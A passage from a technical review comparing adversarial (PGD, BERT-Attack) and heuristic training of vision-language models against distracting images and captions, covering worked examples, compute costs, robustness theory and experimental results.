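In an example with two input numbers, the gradient is (2, −1) and the budget is 0.1. For simplicity, the search starts at zero and the gradient stays constant, although a real program would recompute it after each step. Standard PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so it moves every number by the same amount, here 0.06. Cai and colleagues multiply the gradient itself by a fixed rate, here 0.03.

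| Stage | Sign steps of 0.06 | Raw-gradient steps at rate 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| After the first step | (0.06, −0.06) | (0.06, −0.03) |
| Second step, before clipping | (0.12, −0.12) | (0.12, −0.06) |
| Second step, after clipping | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, −0.06) |
| Estimated rise in loss | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The last row multiplies each change by its gradient value and adds the results. If the gradient is constant, no change within the budget can exceed a total of 0.30. Sign steps reach this maximum quickly because they push every number towards its limit, including numbers that barely affect the loss. Raw-gradient steps put more of the change where the loss is most sensitive. Cai and colleagues argue that this makes the perturbations smoother, more varied and more realistic.

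The size of a raw-gradient step also depends on the size of the gradient. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Cai and colleagues use a rate of 0.1 and a budget of 0.001. A value with a gradient of 0.01 can use up the whole budget in one step, while one with a gradient of 0.00001 moves by only a thousandth of it. Their search starts from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the budget, so if most gradients are very small, the final perturbation will be mostly that noise. Sign steps avoid this problem because even a tiny gradient produces a full step.

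### Changing pixels, embeddings and words

PGD can change the pixels of the mug photograph. Waseda and colleagues use a budget of 2/255, so a red value of 200 can end up anywhere from 198 to 202. No one would notice, and the mug is still red, but many tiny changes that all raise the loss can add up to a large effect. Once rounded to whole pixel values, the result is a picture that someone could upload. However, pixel PGD disturbs the evidence itself rather than adding a distractor for the model to ignore.

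PGD can also change embeddings, as in the work of Cai and colleagues. Suppose the mug question comes with the sentence "The shelves hold blue and green cups." Their method would shift that sentence's embeddings in directions that make "red" less likely. The same procedure works on text and pictures because both are lists of numbers by this stage.

An altered embedding may match no real input, partly because so many values are involved. LLaVA-1.5-7B takes a picture of 336 by 336 pixels, or 338,688 color values, and turns it into 576 embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, about 2.4 million in total. Real pictures can produce only a small fraction of the possible combinations of those numbers, so a change calculated separately for each number will almost always produce a combination that no picture could. A person also can't look at the altered embedding to check that the answer is still "red". The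 small budget keeps it close to the embedding of a real input, which makes a change of meaning less likely, but it still may not resemble a distractor a user would send.

To produce text that someone could type, an adversarial method has to choose between whole words, because a language model has a fixed vocabulary with one embedding per entry. Suppose "blue" is (0.30, −0.20) and "green" is (0.10, 0.40). Adding the raw-gradient change from the table to "blue" gives (0.40, −0.26), which matches no word's embedding. Rounding to the nearest word gives "blue" again and undoes the attack.

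One option is to search for word substitutions. BERT-Attack, which Waseda and colleagues use, finds the words that most affect the loss and tries replacing them with similar words that fit the grammar. For a ten-word caption, a program might run the model ten times, leaving out a different word each time, and then twenty more times to test substitutes for the most important word. Waseda and colleagues allow one changed token per caption, but even one change can reverse the meaning, as changing "left" to "right" would in the mug question. A method that limits the number of changed words therefore also needs to check that the meaning is preserved.

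A continuous relaxation avoids testing every substitute. It lets each position hold a mixture of words, such as 70% "blue" and 30% "green", so that the program can use gradients to adjust the percentages. At the end, the program picks one word for each position, and the effect found for the mixture may partly disappear. Cai and colleagues cite a method of this kind as an inspiration, but they never convert their altered embeddings back into words.

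Changing the image and text together is even harder because the best change to one depends on the other. Waseda and colleagues alter the text first, then run PGD on the image using the altered text. Reversing the order made little difference to their model's robustness.

### Between random and adversarial

Random noise in the embeddings is the simplest intermediate case. It alters the same numbers as embedding PGD but doesn't use the gradient. In the two-number example, a random change to one of the four corners of the allowed square would change the loss by 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 or −0.3. The average change is zero, and half the time the noise makes the question easier. The gap between random and worst-case changes grows with the number of coordinates. With 10,000 equally sensitive coordinates, a random change of full size will typically shift the loss by only about 1% as much as the worst one.

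Random noise is a useful control for PGD. If noise helps as much as PGD, the benefit doesn't come from searching for the model's weaknesses. The two perturbations should be about the same size, though. Cai and colleagues include a version with random noise at σ = 0.05, which is 50 times the budget they give PGD on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so their two versions differ in both the direction and the size of the perturbation.

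A program can use the model's response and still keep the inputs readable by choosing the worst of several heuristic alterations. It makes k altered copies, runs the model on each, and trains the model on the copy with the highest loss. In the mug example, the model might give "red" a probability of 0.90 with noise, 0.85 with a beach photograph beside the original, 0.70 with a pasted blue bowl, and 0.40 with a misleading caption. The losses are 0.11, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.92, so the program keeps the caption. If a later version of the model has a higher loss on the bowl than on the caption, the program will choose the bowl instead. The chosen alteration is an adversarial perturbation by the definition used here, even though each candidate comes from a heuristic recipe. Some developers go further and train an image editor to produce misleading pictures.

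Choosing the altered copy with the highest loss makes faulty training examples more common. If the program accidentally pastes a second, blue mug to the left of the plate, the model may reasonably answer "blue", which gives the copy a high loss and leads the program to pick it. Suppose 5% of all altered copies are faulty, and a faulty copy always has a higher loss than a sound one. Faulty copies would make up 5% of the training examples under random choice, 18.5% if the program picked the worst of four, and 40% if it picked the worst of ten. A heuristic recipe that is accurate enough for random augmentation may therefore need much stricter checks for worst-of-k selection.

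### Training on the altered copies

The easiest way to use an altered copy is to train on it in place of the original, as Li and colleagues do with their three picture alterations. The program can also keep the original and add the copy with the same answer. In both cases, the loss for each copy depends only on the probability the model gives to "red". The loss doesn't directly depend on how the model divides the remaining probability between the other colors, or on what it answered without the distractor.

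Consistency regularization adds a penalty when the model's answers to the original and the copy differ. Let p be its probabilities for the possible answers with the original and q its probabilities with the copy. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) log [ p(a) / q(a) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares both with their average, m:

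JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

Suppose the model gives red, blue, green and yellow probabilities p = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) for the original photograph and q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) with a misleading caption. The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is about 0.25, and the JS divergence is about 0.07. The JS divergence stays the same if p and q are swapped, and it is at most log 2, about 0.69. The KL divergence depends on the order and has no upper limit, so a few extreme disagreements can dominate it.

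The training loss is then the usual loss for the correct answer plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how much consistency matters. The usual loss is essential because a model that always gives every color a probability of 0.25 is perfectly consistent but never favors the correct answer. Consistency can also preserve mistakes, because if the model wrongly answers "blue" for the original, the penalty pulls its answer for the copy towards "blue" too.

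Cai and colleagues compare probabilities across the whole vocabulary at every token of the answer. Huynh and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the answer options, and treat the model's prediction for the single image as a fixed reference. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the undistracted answer worse instead of improving the distracted one.

Huynh and colleagues also tested whether the penalty improves on training with the copies alone. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same data with and without it, then measured circular accuracy on five benchmarks with one to five distractor images. The model averaged 59.3% before fine-tuning, 66.6% after training on the copies, and 69.6% with the KL penalty added at λ = 1, so most of the gain came from the copies. The penalty helped most on a counting benchmark, where the copies alone lowered accuracy from 64.1% to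 56.4% and adding the penalty raised it to 65.8%. All four values of λ did better than no penalty, but the smallest did so by only half a point, and 69.6% is the best of the four results.

### Computing cost

The methods can be compared roughly by how much compute they use. If a forward pass, in which the model processes an example and produces an answer, takes 1 unit, the backward pass that calculates how to change the weights takes about 2, so ordinary training takes about 3 units per example. A PGD step takes about 2 units, 1 for a forward pass and about 1 for a backward pass to the input, which goes through every layer but doesn't calculate changes to the weights.

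| Method | Units per original example | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 3 | 1.0 |
| Heuristic copy in place of the original | 3 | 1.0 |
| Original and one heuristic copy | 6 | 2.0 |
| Original and one copy with random embedding noise | 6 | 2.0 |
| Original and the worst of four heuristic copies | 10 | 3.3 |
| Original and one copy from 2 PGD steps | 10 | 3.3 |
| Original and one copy from 10 PGD steps | 26 | 8.7 |

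A consistency penalty adds almost no computation if the program already processes both copies. Counting copies is a reliable way to estimate computation only if they are all equally long, and they aren't when the program adds whole images. The five versions that Huynh and colleagues make of each question contain 20 images in total, compared with one in the original example.

Cai and colleagues give a lower estimate for PGD, calculating that one step makes training take about 1.67 times as much computation. But they treat the backward pass to the input as negligible and count the final backward pass only once, although it has to cover both the original and the altered copy. In practice, fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B took them 4 hours without PGD and 6 to 6.5 hours with it, an increase of about 50% to 60%. This is well below the rough count, perhaps because their setup kept some training data structures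 in ordinary computer memory, and moving those takes time with or without PGD. The consistency penalty added at most half an hour.

Timings from Waseda and colleagues suggest that the backward pass to the input takes substantial time. When they trained CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text match, an ordinary iteration took 1.13 seconds. An iteration with simple word edits and 2 PGD steps on the pixels took 3.58 seconds, and one with 10 steps took 12.18 seconds. Each additional step thus added about 1.1 seconds, almost as much as a whole ordinary iteration.

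Searching for adversarial words with BERT-Attack was slower still. With 2 PGD steps, using it instead of simple edits raised the time per iteration from 3.58 to 8.79 seconds, even after Waseda and colleagues had simplified the search to only reduce how well each caption matched its own picture. When they used CLIP's full training loss, which compares every caption with every picture in the batch, an iteration took 460.7 seconds. The search improved robustness only slightly, at least with a limit of one token. Under a combined attack on pictures and text, the model trained with BERT-Attack found the right caption 37.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the model trained with simple edits.

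Another advantage of heuristic copies is that a developer can make them once, check them and reuse them for other models. An adversarial copy targets the weaknesses of one model at one point in its training, so the program has to keep making new copies as the weights change.

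## What theory predicts about average-case and worst-case training

The worst-case objective of adversarial training can cover any set of allowed alterations, not only small numerical changes. Heuristic augmentation instead minimizes the average loss over the alterations its recipe produces. Let A be an alteration, Q the distribution the recipe draws from, and S the allowed set. The two objectives are:

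average case: minimize over θ the average, over examples (x, y) and over A drawn from Q, of L(θ, A(x), y)

worst case: minimize over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of [ maximum over A in S of L(θ, A(x), y) ]

If S contains everything the recipe can draw, a low worst-case loss guarantees a low average loss. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model with a 1% error rate over Q could still fail every time on a distractor that the recipe draws 1% of the time. Both objectives depend on the family of alterations the designer chooses, because an alteration outside both Q and S affects neither.

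The worst case also depends on whether the adversary sees each question before choosing a distracting sentence. Suppose each of four stock sentences flips the answers to a different 10 of 100 questions. The average sentence and the worst single sentence both flip 10% of the answers, but an adversary who picks a sentence for each question flips 40%.

Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, study an adversary who must choose one alteration for all inputs. They prove that with enough training examples, minimizing the worst error over a known collection of alterations gives nearly the best achievable error on new examples for every alteration in the collection, though the guarantee doesn't cover alterations outside it. If some model of the chosen type answers correctly under all the alterations, the designer can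 instead train on every altered copy. Such a model may well exist for distractors, since a careful person can still answer the questions.

### A linear example

Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of 0.01, adds the results to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. One example has a score of 0.5, which is its margin. The table shows how far three changes can lower that score.

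| Change | Calculation | Shift in score | Does the answer flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input by 0.01, in the worst direction | 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Every input by 0.01, with random signs | √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 | About 0.01 (one standard deviation) | No |
| 100 inputs by 1, in the worst direction | 100 × 1 × 0.01 | 1.0 | Yes |

Random changes mostly cancel out, so flipping the answer would take a shift of 50 standard deviations. Even the worst of a million random draws would typically lower the score by only about 0.05. Adversarial changes all push the score in the same direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that their combined effect can therefore grow in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no single change gets larger.

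The third change, which represents a pasted object, does as much damage as the adversarial change but alters each affected input by 100 times the budget of 0.01. Protection against small worst-case changes therefore doesn't guarantee protection against large, meaningful ones.

Training on worst-case small changes can even make the model more vulnerable to distracting objects. Suppose training moves all the weight onto 100 inputs, with a weight of 0.1 each, and the example still scores 0.5. The worst small change now shifts the score by only 0.1, which is too little to change the answer. But an object covering those 100 inputs can shift the score by 10, which is enough to change it.

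Raising the budget to 1 would include the object, but it would also let the adversary replace the whole picture, so the original answer would no longer apply. Measuring the total size of the change doesn't solve the problem either. Turning a red mug blue and pasting an unrelated object beside it might each alter 100 inputs by 1. If the question is about the mug's color, the model has to respond to the first change and ignore the second. A designer defining a family of distractors therefore has to specify what the added content means as well as how much it changes the input.

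### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

Noise too weak to flip an answer in the linear example will cause some errors if its standard deviation is large enough. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, show how the rate of such errors relates to the distance of the nearest adversarial example. For a linear model, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and an error rate μ below one half, the distance is

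d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a share μ of a standard normal distribution lies, so it is about −2.33 for an error rate of 1%. The formula assumes that noise leaves the correct answer unchanged. The proof uses the flat boundary that separates a linear model's correct answers from its errors. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, and an error occurs when it exceeds d.

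If a model makes errors on 1% of copies of a picture with random noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away from the original. A typical noisy copy of a picture with 3,072 color values is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. A model can therefore be right on 99% of large random changes and still fail on a tiny change chosen to cause an error.

Neural networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors of several image classifiers were at roughly the distances the formula predicts. This doesn't mean the networks are linear around each picture, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they are more nonlinear in adversarial directions than in random ones. The formula can still be roughly accurate if this nonlinearity doesn't move the decision boundary much. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) likewise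 derives bounds for nonlinear classifiers that depend on how curved the boundary is.

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any model. If a model gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The bound comes from expanding the set of inputs the model gets wrong by a fixed distance in every direction. Among all sets with the same probability under the noise, one with a flat boundary gains the least probability from this expansion, so a set of any other shape covers half of the noisy copies after expanding by the same distance or less.

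This means a model must make few errors on noisy pictures to be adversarially robust around them, but few errors don't guarantee robustness, because they could be scattered so widely that one lies near every picture. Training against small worst-case changes should therefore help with Gaussian noise more reliably than training on noise helps against an adversary. In their experiments, each kind of training gave some protection against the other kind of perturbation.

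The inequality doesn't cover other corruptions or pasted objects. Adversarial training lowered one classifier's accuracy from 86% to 55% under the most severe contrast change.

### When protection against one family costs protection against another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that some pairs of perturbation families conflict. In their model, an example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong input that usually equals the label, and many weak inputs that each lean slightly towards it. One adversary can change every input a little, while the other has a limited total change that it can concentrate on one input.

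For example, suppose the strong input equals the label 95% of the time, and each of 10,000 weak inputs has a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The first adversary can change each input by 0.04, and the second can make changes that add up to 2.

| Model uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with small changes everywhere | Accuracy with one large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong input | 95% | 95% | 0% |
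| The sum of the weak inputs | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Small changes to the inputs hardly affect the strong one but reverse the average of every weak one. A total change of 2 can turn the strong input from +1 to −1 but barely affects the sum of the weak inputs, which is typically around 200 in size.

No model can do well against both adversaries, because its average error rate across the two is at least 50%. Suppose an example is labeled +1 and the first adversary reverses the weak inputs, so the strong input points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. If an example is labeled −1 and the second adversary reverses the strong input, the result has exactly the same distribution but the opposite label. Any gain in accuracy in one case is therefore an equal loss in the other. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker conflict between small changes and image shifts. With shifts of up to three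 pixels, one model can keep its error below 10% against small changes and another can do so against shifts, but any single model averages at least about 42.5% error across the two.

The proof doesn't cover distractors, because both of its adversaries overwrite evidence so that the altered examples no longer show which label is correct, while a distractor leaves that evidence in place. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model that resists both small pixel changes and pasted objects, though training may still fail to find one, or a small model may lack the capacity.

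There is some experimental evidence that training against one kind of attack can weaken resistance to another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) took an image classifier already trained to resist small pixel changes and fine-tuned it on one attack at a time. Further training on small pixel changes improved resistance to most "semantic" attacks, such as natural corruptions, while training on most semantic attacks weakened resistance to small pixel changes. This asymmetry may arise partly because the classifier started with resistance to small pixel changes that it could lose.

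Training on each family separately may also not prepare a model for combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh show that combining small pixel changes with rotations and shifts can do more damage than either alone, even when the adversary scales both down to share one budget. A model trained on pasted objects and on misleading captions may similarly perform worse when both appear together.

### When consistency carries over to a new family

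The effect of a consistency penalty on an unseen family of alterations depends on what the model has to change to satisfy it. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) analyzes a related penalty on variation, the largest difference in a model's internal features between any two alterations of the same input. If the test family includes the training family along with other alterations, and the final classifier and the loss respond smoothly, the extra loss on the test family is at most a constant times the variation on that family.

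During training, however, the designer can measure variation only on the training family, so Dai and colleagues ask when low variation there guarantees low variation on the test family. There is no guarantee if the training family contains only the unaltered input, because every model then has zero variation in training. The guarantee holds if the features are linear functions of the input, the changes are limited in size, and no input direction affects the features more than a fixed number of times as strongly as any other. The last condition prevents a model from becoming insensitive to the training changes while remaining highly sensitive to other changes.

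The guarantee weakens as the test changes get larger. In the linear example, the small worst-case change has a straight-line length of 1 and the pasted object has a length of 10. To keep features from moving more than 0.5 under any change of length 10, training would have to keep them from moving more than 0.05 under changes of length 1. The condition that makes the proof work also conflicts with what a VLM has to do, because a model that ignores the object while reading the mug's color must be much more sensitive in some directions than in others.

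*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer bound that does not require the test family to include the training family. It limits the gap in loss between the two families by the sum of how far each can move the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Training directly reduces only the training family's term. If noise moves the logits by 0.1 and misleading captions move them by 3, training that eliminates the effect of noise lowers the sum only from 3.1 to 3, unless it also happens to reduce the effect of the captions.

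In practice, penalties based on adversarial changes and on random noise both helped image classifiers against several unseen attacks in the same work. In the strictest test, which required the classifier to get an image right under all twelve attacks, each penalty raised accuracy only from 0.1% to about 6%.

A model can also satisfy the penalty by recognizing the recipe. Let e be the evidence for the correct answer, c the pull of a distractor, and r a mark that equals 1 when the input looks like the training recipe and 0 otherwise. Compare two models:

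- Model 1: score = e
- Model 2: score = e + (1 − r) × c

On clean examples c is 0, and on altered training copies r is 1, so both models score e throughout training and have zero consistency penalty. On a new kind of distractor, r is 0. If e is 0.5 and c is −1, Model 1 still scores 0.5, but Model 2 scores −0.5 and gives the wrong answer. Both models would fit more examples from the same recipe equally well. Varying the position, length and source of the distractors makes the mark harder to find.

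An adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits learned a shortcut of this kind. Most pixels are either 0 or 1 (ink), and training allowed changes of up to 0.3. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer had learned cutoffs at about 0.3 and 0.7, which largely remove such changes. The cutoffs work only if the changes stay within the training limit. Ford and colleagues tested the same classifier on pepper noise, which alters scattered pixels by more than 0.3. Its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary classifier.

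### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Recent proofs cover simplified versions of transformers, the type of network used in VLMs. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) trains a model on many classification tasks with adversarially altered inputs. The model is then given unaltered, labeled examples of a new task in its prompt and classifies an adversarially altered input. With enough layers and examples, its error approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve under attack. Ordinary training can't achieve this, even with unlimited data. However, the alterations in testing come from the same family as those in training, so the proof covers new tasks but not new families of alterations.

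*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) comes closer to a result across families. Fu and Wang ask why training on altered embeddings can protect language models against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful content. They train a simplified transformer on worst-case embedding changes and test it on changes to the original inputs. Their upper limit on the test error falls as the training budget grows, though the error itself may not. This supports the idea that training on embedding changes can protect against changes to real inputs, which matters for methods like that of Cai and colleagues. However, their attack makes bounded changes to existing examples in the prompt, whereas a distractor adds new content.

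*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) models misleading context more directly. It predicts that adding more misleading examples to the prompt makes the answer easier to flip, while more layers or training on longer prompts make the model more resistant. The first prediction fits Huynh and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls as the number of distracting images grows. The paper doesn't analyze training on misleading examples.

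Random changes can also do more harm than the linear example suggests. They average out to zero in that example, but in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026), typos and formatting changes systematically shift a model's average outputs because the model is nonlinear. Making the model less sensitive reduces the spread around the shifted average but can leave the shift in place.

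The line that Wang and colleagues fitted to LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.55m − 1.05 for an original margin of m, shows such a shift. Subtracting 1.05 can flip an answer, whereas multiplying by 0.55 alone keeps the margin's sign. Adding 1.05 back would restore the original answer wherever the line holds exactly. But the same correction would turn some correct "no" answers into "yes" on inputs without a passage, so the model would still need to detect when a distractor is present.

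### Assumptions that fail for large VLMs

Most of these proofs cover changes to an input's existing numbers that keep its length the same, but adding a caption or photograph makes the input longer. Montasser and colleagues exclude changes in length from one of their guarantees, which covers inputs written as strings of zeros and ones. A designer could reserve empty positions for added content, but filling them would be a far larger change than adversarial training normally allows.

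The bounds on loss also need a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues note that some operations inside language models may have no such limit that holds for all inputs. Even where one exists, multiplying the limits of dozens of layers can give a bound too large to be useful. The proofs of Kumano and of Fu and Wang also simplify attention by leaving out the step that makes the weights add up to one. In a real VLM, that step lets added content take weight away from the evidence.

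Worst-case theory also assumes that training finds the most damaging alteration. PGD finds only an approximate maximum even for small pixel changes, and no procedure can check every caption or photograph someone might add. Even if a model has a low loss on the distractors a search finds, its loss may therefore be higher on others in the same family.

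## Training experiments that use heuristic perturbations only

Heuristic training doesn't require a search for damaging inputs, so it is practical to repeat with many datasets and training methods. Several groups have trained models on randomly altered pictures, irrelevant extra images or cluttered instructions, without an adversarial version for comparison. Some tested the models on distractors, while others only measured accuracy on ordinary questions.

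### Altered pictures in mathematics training

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on problems with and without their three picture alterations, which place an unrelated picture beside the original, faintly blend one into it, or rotate it slightly. They repeated the comparison on five datasets with three training methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a correct worked answer.
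- Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes a correct answer more likely relative to an incorrect one.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

The altered pictures raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks in all fifteen comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, with a mean of 0.9. Li and colleagues report a mean gain of about 2 percentage points, but their figures are relative increases, so they list a rise from 53.3% to 54.4% as 2.1%. Chance could explain a one-point gain in any single pair of models, but it is unlikely to explain gains in all fifteen.

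They also trained on one alteration at a time, using the geometry problems in the GeoQA dataset. The table shows average accuracy on the same four benchmarks.

| Alteration in training | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.3% |
| Unrelated picture alongside | 50.7% | 51.3% | 54.1% |
| Faint blend with another picture | 50.9% | 51.7% | 53.6% |
| Small rotation | 50.5% | 50.6% | 53.3% |
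| One of these three at random | 51.3% | 52.5% | 54.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 49.6% | 50.1% | 53.9% |
| Cropping | 50.1% | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| Blur | 47.4% | 40.4% | 52.3% |

The unrelated picture and the blend helped with every method, and choosing among the three alterations at random worked best. Rotation had mixed effects. Among 5,194 questions of four types, the model trained with rotation solved 15 more geometry problems than the baseline, but 14 fewer about counting, tables and science. The model trained with the unrelated picture did better on all four types and solved 45 more problems in total.

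Li and colleagues made the corruptions in the last three rows deliberately severe, so these results do not show that corruptions are worse training material than distractors. The noise had a standard deviation of 300, more than the range of ordinary pixel values, and the crops kept only half the picture. The damage was greatest with SFT and DPO, probably because the target answer stays the same even when the diagram is unreadable, which trains the model to state details it can't see. In GRPO the model writes its own answers from the altered diagram. If they are all wrong, they all get the same reward and the question has almost no effect on training.

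Li and colleagues also trained three stronger models further with altered pictures, and the models' scores rose by 0.4 to 0.6 points. They compared each model only with its version before this further training, so the extra training alone might explain the gains.

*NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses noisy pictures without training the model to answer from them. In its version of ordinary GRPO, the model writes twelve answers from the clean diagram, and each gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage that answer. If all twelve are correct, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

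In NoisyRollout, the model writes six answers from the clean diagram and six from a copy with Gaussian noise. Suppose all six answers from the clean diagram are correct, but three from the noisy copy are wrong because the model misread it. The average reward is then 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of about +0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7. NoisyRollout then updates the model as if it had written all twelve answers from the clean diagram. The noise leads the model to make misreadings, and the update makes it less likely to repeat them when the diagram is clean. NoisyRollout reduces the noise as training goes on, because answers from a badly degraded diagram would otherwise differ too much from those the model now writes from the clean one.

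After training with perturbations on 2,100 geometry problems, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 59.2% on five other benchmarks, compared with 57.2% after ordinary GRPO with the same number of answers and 53.3% before training. Sampling the clean answers more randomly, a simpler way to get variety, did not close the gap. The gain over ordinary GRPO was only 0.8 to 1.1 points with a larger training set, a 32-billion-parameter model or both.

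The result also depends on the strength of the noise. Accuracy rose steadily up to an initial setting of 500 and fell at 550, and training broke down at 600. The 59.2% comes from the best of these settings, so it may be slightly too high.

Neither trial tested its models on distractors. Li and colleagues found that training with a second picture improves accuracy on questions without one, perhaps because it makes the model read diagrams more carefully. It is unknown whether the model also became better at ignoring an irrelevant picture. The noise results are even weaker evidence about distraction, because Sun and colleagues found that a model's resistance to corruptions can differ from its resistance to meaningful distractors.

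### Finding the right picture is not enough

Huynh and colleagues tested distraction directly, using 9,052 questions from five benchmarks, each about a single image. Adding five irrelevant images lowered scores by an average of 13.3 points. To check whether this was because the models used the wrong image, they asked the models which image was relevant.

For LLaVA-OneVision, that explanation is largely right. With six images to choose from, it picked the relevant one only 26% to 34% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Qwen2.5-VL was much better at this. On CLEVR, a set of questions about the sizes of simple shapes, it picked the right image 99.4% of the time, but its accuracy in answering the questions fell from 87.7% to 67.7%.

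Telling Qwen2.5-VL which image was relevant and instructing it to ignore the others recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost across the five benchmarks. Deleting the other images after the model had correctly selected the relevant one restored its accuracy completely. Huynh and colleagues conclude that irrelevant images interfere with the answer even when the model has identified the relevant image.

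Naming the image may be more useful than its average gain of 2.3 points suggests. It recovered 11.6 of the 20.0 lost points on CLEVR and 11.4 of 23.0 on What'sUp, which asks where objects are relative to each other. On the other three benchmarks it lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and by 4 to 8 points even with a single distractor. The prompt that names the image also has differently worded answer instructions, which may have caused some of this drop. Huynh and colleagues did not measure the effect of the new wording by testing it on single images.

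The attention experiments used 2,323 questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly with one image and wrongly with six. Blocking connections from the distractors to the text in layers 9 to 17 repaired 47% of these failures. Blocking every connection from the distractors in those layers repaired 56%, mostly the same questions. Blocking only the direct connections from the distractors to the position that produces the answer repaired 3%, which is further evidence that most of the harm first passes through other text, such as the question.

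The repair rate depended on which layers were blocked. Blocking distractor-to-text connections in layers 0 to 8 repaired 19% of failures, compared with 7% in layers 18 to 27. Blocking attention between images repaired 29% in the early layers and 10% in the middle ones. Some interference between images therefore probably occurs early, before the information reaches the text.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to blocking attention between images. *More Images, More Problems?* (2026), where the method comes from, applies it during fine-tuning so that the model can adapt. Huynh and colleagues applied it to a finished model, and their version also cut every image, including the relevant one, off from the start of the prompt. That may be why it spoiled 57% of the correct answers. When they fine-tuned with such a block in later layers, it didn't cause this damage, but the model averaged 67.0%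 with distractors, barely more than the 66.6% from training on the same data without the block.

### Training with irrelevant pictures

Blocking connections requires knowing in advance which images are distractors. Huynh and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 12,708 questions about everyday scenes, science, medical images and mathematics, each with zero, one, two, four and eight distractor images. They added a small set of trainable weights to the language model and left the image encoder unchanged, so any improvement had to come from how the language model used the encoder's output. No training questions came from the five test benchmarks.

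The table compares the original model with the best trained one, which also used a consistency loss. The scores are circular accuracy.

| Benchmark | Original, one image | Original, five distractors | Trained, one image | Trained, five distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 70.7% | 36.4% | 86.7% | 79.5% |
| What'sUp | 92.2% | 52.7% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| BLINK | 50.6% | 44.7% | 57.1% | 52.3% |
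| CV-Bench | 72.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% | 64.9% |
| MIMIC | 68.0% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 64.6% |
| Average | 70.7% | 51.4% | 74.8% | 67.0% |

With five distractors, average accuracy rose by about 16 points, and more than half of that gain came from CLEVR. Accuracy on single images also rose by 4 points, so some of the gain is unrelated to distraction. The drop in accuracy caused by the five distractors is a better measure of resistance, and it shrank from 19.3 points to 7.8. Training on the same copies without the consistency loss shrank it to 7.9. The consistency loss therefore raised accuracy by about the same amount with and without distractors, and the distractor examples seem to account for the added resistance.

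It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from the distractors, because Huynh and colleagues did not train a model on the same questions without them. Ordinary practice with multiple-choice questions might make a model less sensitive to the order of the options, which would raise circular accuracy in every column. The attention measurements give some independent evidence that the distractors contributed. After training, the words of the question attended less to distractors and more to the relevant image, mainly in layers 9 to 17. This shift occurred with and without the consistency loss and was largest on CLEVR and What'sUp, where accuracy also improved most.

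The tests included three and five distractors, counts that were absent from training but within the range it covered. Accuracy improved by 10.1 points with three distractors and 15.7 with five. All the distractors in these tests were randomly chosen images that could not be used to answer the question. Huynh and colleagues did not test the trained models on misleading captions, pasted objects or images chosen to suggest a wrong answer, and they used the black rectangles only on untrained models.

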